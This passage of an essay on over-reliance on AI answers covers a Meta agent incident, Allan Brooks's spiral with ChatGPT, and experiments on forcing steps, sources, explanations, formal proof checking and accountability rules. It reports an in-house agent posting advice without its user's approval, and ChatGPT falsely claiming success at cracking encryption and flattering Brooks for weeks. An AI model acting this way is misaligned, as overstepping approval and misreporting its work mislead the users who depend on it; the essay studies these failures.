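*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a 2026 comment in the journal *Endoscopy*, describes a study in Japan by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection kept improving over three years. But doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without the AI detector as in the group with it. The comment suggests that the detector may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. The study was observational, so this is a hypothesis.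 If it is correct, hospital staff who tracked only the overall detection rate would think the tool was working well.

So far, there is very little evidence that clinicians lose skill by using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only the Polish study.

### A forum post at Meta

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. According to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), the colleague followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data without permission. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The Information broke the story, relying on internal communications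 and an incident report.

The agent posted its answer without permission, and headlines blamed a "rogue" AI, but the agent changed no settings and opened no data. In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton says that the agent only answered a question, and that the engineer who followed the answer could have avoided the incident with more knowledge or "other checks". The engineer would have had to test the advice somewhere harmless or ask someone who knew the system. Clayton also says that the person dealing with the agent knew it was a bot, citing a disclaimer in the footer and the person's own reply on the thread.

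Two people could have caught the mistake. The agent's answer appeared before the engineer who consulted it could approve it, and the colleague who read the answer may have assumed that someone had approved it. That is a guess, but the managers in the ALEX-3 experiment also tended to see checking as somebody else's job.

Meta has an interest in presenting this as one employee's mistake. According to Privacy Guides, an employee told The Information that other security issues also made the incident more severe. A system in which one person's mistake can expose so much data probably has other weaknesses. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data, and there was reportedly no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. The public accounts don't reveal what the advice was, so outsiders can't judge whether a competent engineer should have recognized it as bad. The Verge notes that a human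 could have posted the same bad advice, but might have tested it first.

### Allan Brooks and the theory of changing numbers

The damage at Meta came from one answer, whereas Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lives outside Toronto, exchanged messages with ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025. He came to believe that he and the chatbot had made a mathematical discovery that could break the internet's security. He later gave the transcript to reporters, and most of the account below comes from The New York Times' *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

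Brooks had used ChatGPT for years, including for recipes and for advice during his divorce. "I always felt like it was right," he told the newspaper. Then he asked it about the number pi, and remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Together they developed "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT wrote real programs that used the theory to try to crack standard encryption, but when they made little progress, it falsely told Brooks that it had succeeded. Brooks, who never finished high school, couldn't tell that the claim was false. At ChatGPT's urging, he warned security agencies in Canada and the United States.

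Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, reviewed the material for the newspaper and wasn't persuaded. He said it blurred the precise technical meanings of words with looser ones.

Brooks was more careful than Feldman. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the work was real or whether he was deluded, and each time it reassured him. This couldn't work as a check, because the answers came from the source he was trying to check. A language model bases each reply partly on the conversation so far, which by then described a great discovery. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who read the transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on the scene instead of stopping it. Sycophancy also made ChatGPT more likely to reassure him. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran the company's own tools on one conversation of more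 than 200 messages. The tools found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91 percent.

The reassurance was persuasive, but it was weak evidence. If ChatGPT rejected false theories half of the time, and each answer were independent of the last, a false theory would get fifty approvals in a row about once in a quadrillion attempts. Anyone who believed this about ChatGPT would have been right to be convinced. But if ChatGPT would have approved the theory whether or not it was true, the fifty approvals were not evidence for it. Someone who takes a chatbot for a superior and honest mind will make the first assumption without realizing it.

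His friends did little to check his beliefs either. Some shared his excitement, and his best friend told him he might be onto something. Most of the experts he wrote to didn't answer, and ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were so serious. When his brother told him to snap out of it, Milton reports, ChatGPT wrote a long message explaining why he wasn't having delusions of grandeur.

Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, convinced Brooks that his discovery was false, but only the second time he consulted it. According to Milton, Brooks first described his theories in a leading way, and Gemini replied that if they held up, his mind would be "almost unprecedented in human history". On 24 May he started a new chat, described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical, and asked how likely he was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching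 0%)". For the next half hour he passed each chatbot's messages to the other, until ChatGPT admitted that the discovery was false.

The second Gemini chat worked because it began without the story and without a hint of the answer Brooks wanted, not simply because Gemini was more honest than ChatGPT. When The New York Times gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation and asked them to continue it, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started.

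Even that was a weak check of the mathematics, since Gemini judged the odds from a description and didn't work through a proof. A better check had been available for a week. Milton reports that one cryptography expert had replied to Brooks with puzzles to crack. Whether the method recovers the hidden message doesn't depend on how the question is worded. But Brooks would have had to send the solution back to the expert, because ChatGPT's own report of success wasn't evidence that the method had worked.

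A check like this has since become more important, because the odds that Gemini relied on have changed. An amateur who claims to have made a discovery with a chatbot's help is no longer almost certainly wrong. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that in 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, got ChatGPT to solve a problem that had been open for 60 years with a single prompt. Price's result answered a question that mathematicians had already stated precisely, and he posted it on a website for such problems, where others could examine it.

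It isn't clear how far Brooks's case generalizes to other users. He had no history of mental illness. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, thought he showed signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and that his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disputes the role of cannabis, and the therapist he began seeing in July didn't think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. The Times heard of him because he posted about his experience online, and ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. In November 2025 he sued OpenAI, alleging it had released the model without adequate testing. The company called his experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. Its later models are less sycophantic.

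### Failures without a comparison

A single well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible, and a transcript or court ruling can also show how it happened. For example, Meta's agent and ChatGPT both carried disclaimers. A line at the bottom of every ChatGPT conversation warned that it could make mistakes, and Brooks read more than a million words in conversations that displayed this warning. A standing disclaimer can therefore fail to prompt an effective check.

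Collections of such cases cannot show how common the failures are, because they include only cases that went wrong. If the engineer had asked about a different fuel and copied a correct figure, she would have been just as careless, but nobody would have written about her. Reporters and judges also pick out the most damaging or strangest failures, which may have different causes from ordinary ones.

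Cases also cannot show whether people would have done better without the AI. In a hypothetical court that receives 1,000 briefs a year, 30 misstate the law when lawyers write them unaided. When all the lawyers use a chatbot, ten briefs cite invented cases and ten contain other errors. A database of AI inventions would go from zero to ten, even though the number of bad briefs fell from 30 to 20. With different numbers, the total could rise. Finding out whether errors have actually risen or fallen would require checking every citation in a random sample of real briefs from before and after chatbots arrived, including briefs nobody had complained about.

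## Trials of ways to make people check answers

Telling people that chatbots can be wrong isn't always enough to make them check. Steven Feldman had good reason to know that chatbots invent cases, and Allan Brooks had a warning at the bottom of every conversation. Researchers and institutions have tried changing what the user has to do, what the answer contains, how easy it is to check, and who is responsible for it. A good remedy makes people accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones.

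### Answering first

A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that makes someone think before they can accept an AI's answer. The best-known test, which is older than ChatGPT, is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, and on a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient. Some people saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it.

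When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people with a forcing step. Forcing steps raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent, but people with no AI found it 49 percent of the time on the same meals. The forcing steps therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

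Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with a forcing step and 56 percent without one. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy a little when the AI was right, and the averages imply a fall from about 72 to about 67 percent. People also found the system more complex with a forcing step.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had their 400 participants answer two hard logic problems and estimate by eye the number of beans or sweets in two photographs of jars. Participants then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right on half of the logic problems, and answered again. Some saw plain advice. For others, the researchers added a reminder to verify the advice, highlighted the words the model was least sure of, or removed the final answer so that people had to work it out from the reasoning. The table covers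 logic problems on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Took good advice | Resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer removed | 58% | 63% |

Even after committing to their own answer, people with plain advice gave in to more than half of the bad advice. Highlighting and removing the answer made them more resistant to bad advice. They also seemed to take less of the good advice, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the reminder improved the balance between taking good advice and resisting bad advice, but not for the jars. None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy, and people took longer when the answer was removed.

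The one-line reminder worked best, which is odd given how little the warning helped Brooks. Bo and colleagues, whose participants saw only four pieces of advice, suggest that reminders work on new users or in short sessions, but that people learn to ignore them.

### Giving a reason

Another forcing step makes people say why they accept an answer. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this in a university data science course. Students drafted a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 gave each of them four sound and four deliberately flawed suggestions for improving it. One of the flawed ones, for example, offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. All the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. Half of the 129 students in the main comparison only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other half also had to write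 a brief reason each time.

Students who had to give reasons accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent among those who only had to choose. They accepted 86 percent of the sound suggestions, compared with 81 percent, a difference that could be chance. Requiring reasons is one of the few remedies that reduced over-reliance without visibly increasing under-reliance.

Among students who didn't simply accept everything, the intervention raised the typical time spent deciding from two minutes to five. The average student accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion. If only one suggestion in eight were flawed, which is closer to the rate for a decent writing tool, the same three extra minutes per student would prevent one bad change for every four students.

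Many of the reasons were shallow. One student accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the reason "Not really necessary". Looking up the references would have exposed them, but few of the reasons suggest that anyone did, so the requirement may have helped mainly by slowing people down.

Asking people questions about an AI's plan has weaker support. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for workplace writing tasks. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. They report in their summary that the assumptions questions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But the reduction was statistically significant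 only relative to the "what if" questions, not relative to no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, people who answered the assumptions questions were less likely to judge the work correctly than people with no questions. Neither kind of question significantly increased under-reliance or mental effort. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the "what if" group over-relied the most.

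Forcing steps can also fail completely. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such steps didn't reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Thinking harder helps when people have evidence to compare with the AI's answer, such as a photograph of the meal, but the engineer had nothing like that to compare with the chatbot's 28.0.

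### Training

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared students who attended a workshop on AI with students who didn't, whereas the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had no untrained group. Both groups of students worked on a science task with suggested prompts, some too vague to get a good answer. The trained students accepted 52 percent of the vague prompts, and the untrained students 67 percent. The trained students also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74 versus 79 percent), though this difference could be due to chance. They were better at judging whether the AI's answers were correct, especially when the prompt was clear.

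Training can have opposite effects on different people. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial that showed people their mistakes on logic questions and showed them that the AI could be wrong. People who had overrated themselves tended to ignore good advice, and the tutorial seemed to help them slightly. People who had underrated themselves learned that they were better than they thought, but then used the AI's advice less well and got more questions wrong. The researchers suspect that the tutorial left them feeling superior to the AI. People who think a chatbot is far cleverer than they are may well belong to this second group, so a course that only boosts their confidence could lead them to reject correct answers.

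### Watching how people work

Training and forcing steps take up everyone's time, even that of people who already check. An alternative is to interrupt only those who seem to be over-relying. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in how 77 people clicked, scrolled and typed. Participants used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip, and the researchers had inserted plausible errors into its replies.

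People who let more errors through tended to skip the instructions, paste in whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's reply. Some had doubts and asked a follow-up question, but accepted the error anyway. People who let fewer through read the task carefully and edited what they pasted.

Liu and colleagues did not test any remedy based on these signs. An alarm could also go off for people who paste in correct answers, because they make the same movements as people who paste in mistakes. And the software would have to record nearly everything a person does on the page, which many employees would dislike.

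### Sources and clarifying questions

Changing the answer itself requires less effort from the user. Adding sources has had the most promising results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. Junk sources or broken links would presumably not help, according to the paper.

A real source can mislead people when it seems to support a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians first answered questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

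| | No source seemed to support the AI | A source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: physician switched | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: physician held firm | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

The physicians used the sources sensibly. On questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 93 percent of the time when most of them thought a source supported its answer, and 66 percent of the time otherwise. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, the physicians usually switched to it. These figures don't show that the sources caused the switches to right or wrong answers, because every physician saw sources and the physicians decided which ones were supportive. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously.

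A chatbot can also improve an answer by first asking what the user needs. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), clarifying questions raised agreement with correct responses from 61 to 76 percent. Agreement with flawed paragraphs also rose, from 57 to 66 percent, though that rise could be due to chance. People who got the questions were more likely to agree with a flawed paragraph when its error was related to something the chatbot had asked about. Readers may assume that if a chatbot asked about a requirement, it got that requirement right.

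### Explanations and opposing arguments

Many chatbots now explain their answers or display a summary of their reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether this helps people judge answers to problems they can't solve themselves. They showed 125 people with a high-school education answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were right, and participants earned money for correctly judging which ones.

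The last column of the table is calculated from the first two, assuming that a better AI would not change how often people accept right answers or how often they accept wrong ones.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements correct (AI right half of the time) | Judgements correct if AI were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% | 59% |
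| An argument for it | 74% | 58% | 58% | 71% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% | 72% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% | 64% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% | 66% |

Seeing an argument for the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Palod and colleagues' figures show that people who saw the model's full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, which doesn't support their claim that the reasoning had the same effect as the argument.

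People shown arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they accepted more right answers than people shown no explanation. Both improvements were about seven points and could easily be due to chance, since each group had only 25 people.

The last column shows why this remedy may work better with a poor AI than with a good one. When nearly all the answers are right, arguing against them mostly makes people reject right answers. Someone who accepted every answer would score 90 percent, higher than every row in that column.

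*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in an older experiment. Its 140 participants sorted news items into business, entertainment or politics, which people could do with about 80 percent accuracy alone. The AI, a text classifier, played one of three roles. As a recommender it named a category, as an analyser it gave the evidence for and against each category, and as a devil's advocate it argued against the person's choice. The analyser resembles the less oracular answers that Cheng and colleagues trained chatbots to give.

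Ma and colleagues tested an AI as a recommender, an analyser and a devil's advocate, and told participants how accurate it was. When it was 90 percent accurate, people did best with the recommender, and the other two roles made them miss more of the AI's right answers. When it was 65 percent accurate, the analyser and the devil's advocate both reduced over-reliance, but the devil's advocate also made people miss more right answers. The analyser's group had the highest final accuracy, though its lead over the recommender's group could be chance. A designer who knows the AI's accuracy could choose the role to match. But a chatbot that is excellent at conversions and poor at obscure fuel data would need a different role for each question.

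### Proofs that a program can check

People are more likely to benefit from an explanation when it makes the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking took less effort than solving the problem. The most extreme way to reduce that effort is to have a program check the answer, as mathematicians did in November 2026 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

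Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. A program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The rules are the same whether Claude or a professor wrote the step, and fluent prose can't make the kernel accept a false one.

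The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after confirming four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that formal statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid according to several proof checkers, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

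Sutherland (2026) published his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the release. All 175,187 files of the proof compiled, and its main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that adds its conclusion as an axiom. Sutherland, who is at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had found the proof. His checks alone were therefore not fully independent, but other people could repeat them without Claude.

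Together, the checks show that the formal statement follows from the axioms. A person still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The proof is then trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept it, but the original conjecture would remain unproven.

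That danger was small for the Riemann hypothesis. People had added a formal statement of it to Lean's library before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could quietly replace it with an easier one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the statement.

Most everyday questions can't have a checker like this. The heating value of coke has to be measured, and no set of axioms implies that it is 24.8. "Is my partner upset with me?" has no formal statement for a program to test. Computer code is in between, because people can run tests on it, but someone has to decide what the program should do. For the engineer, the best substitute would be an answer that names a published table and the row to look at, so that checking it would take a minute.

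### Making a person answer for the work

Even when a proof has been checked, its authors may not understand it. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the leading theoretical computer science conference STOC, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. Under the committee's new rules for 2027, submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may be an author of more than five. STOC's *Call for Papers* says that every author must be human and is responsible for the submission. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

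Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the talk but not to give it. An author who has to explain a proof on camera has a strong reason to work through it first, though someone can still give a clear talk about a proof with a gap in it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, so a correct result can be rejected because its authors can't explain it. This may be reasonable for a conference, because attendees want to ask the authors questions.

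The committee calls the rules experiments, but nobody has tested them the way researchers tested written reasons or opposing arguments. All submissions face the same rules, so there is no comparison group. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee thought it reasonable to expect. It is unclear whether the limit of five reduced the number much. The committee will announce its decisions in February 2027.

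Other measures are also in use before there is good evidence that they work. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who already require students to log a written reason for each decision about AI output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which gives some support to making a named person responsible. Among the chatbot experiments, the nearest test is Shaw and Nave's combination of pay and feedback, but it rewarded people for right answers and didn't ask anyone to take responsibility for them. Being responsible for his briefs didn't stop Feldman from repeatedly citing invented cases in them.

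### Checking a market figure

Suppose the engineer's firm is thinking of making a sensor that measures how wet a load of coke is. Development would cost $300,000, and the director will approve it only if customers in the country spend at least $10 million a year on such sensors. Ruth asks a chatbot how big this market is, and it answers "$480 million a year".

She doesn't know how often the chatbot is right about questions like this, but she can still decide whether to check. If the figure is wrong, the firm could lose the whole $300,000. Even if the chatbot were right 99 percent of the time and her check caught only 60 percent of errors, the check would be worth $1,800 by the rule for when a check pays. That is twenty hours of her time at $90 an hour, so she sets aside an afternoon for it.

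Before showing Omar the chatbot's figure of $480 million, she asks him for his own estimate. He thinks of the foundries he has dealt with and says "maybe five million". That isn't enough to reject the chatbot's figure, but if he had seen it first, he might never have mentioned his own.

Ruth asks the chatbot for its source and opens the page, rather than asking whether it is sure. The page is a real press release from a market research company, and it contains the $480 million figure. If she were in a hurry, she would stop here and count the figure as confirmed, much as the physicians gave in to a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it. But the release covers every kind of moisture sensor worldwide, including those for grain, paper and soil.

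The chatbot's figure is therefore for a different market, and Ruth still needs one for hers. She works out the most that customers could be spending. A government register lists 400 sites in the country that burn coke. A supplier tells her on the phone that a sensor costs $15,000 and lasts five years, and that no site needs more than two. That comes to $6,000 a year for each site:

400 × $6,000 = $2.4 million a year

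The chatbot's figure would be right only if each site spent $1.2 million a year on sensors. Ruth also considers whether her own estimate could be wrong. The register may be out of date, but it would have to be missing more than 1,200 sites for the market to reach $10 million. Omar's guess, twice hers, is also well below the threshold.

She stops after two hours. She still doesn't know whether the market is worth $1 million or $2.4 million, but the director would turn the project down either way. If the ceiling had been $12 million, the true figure could have been on either side of the threshold, and it would have been worth phoning a dozen of the sites to ask what they spend.

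In the proposal, Ruth replaces the $480 million with "at most $2.4 million" and adds the register, the supplier's prices, the sum and her name. The director can now check the figure in five minutes without asking a chatbot or trusting her.
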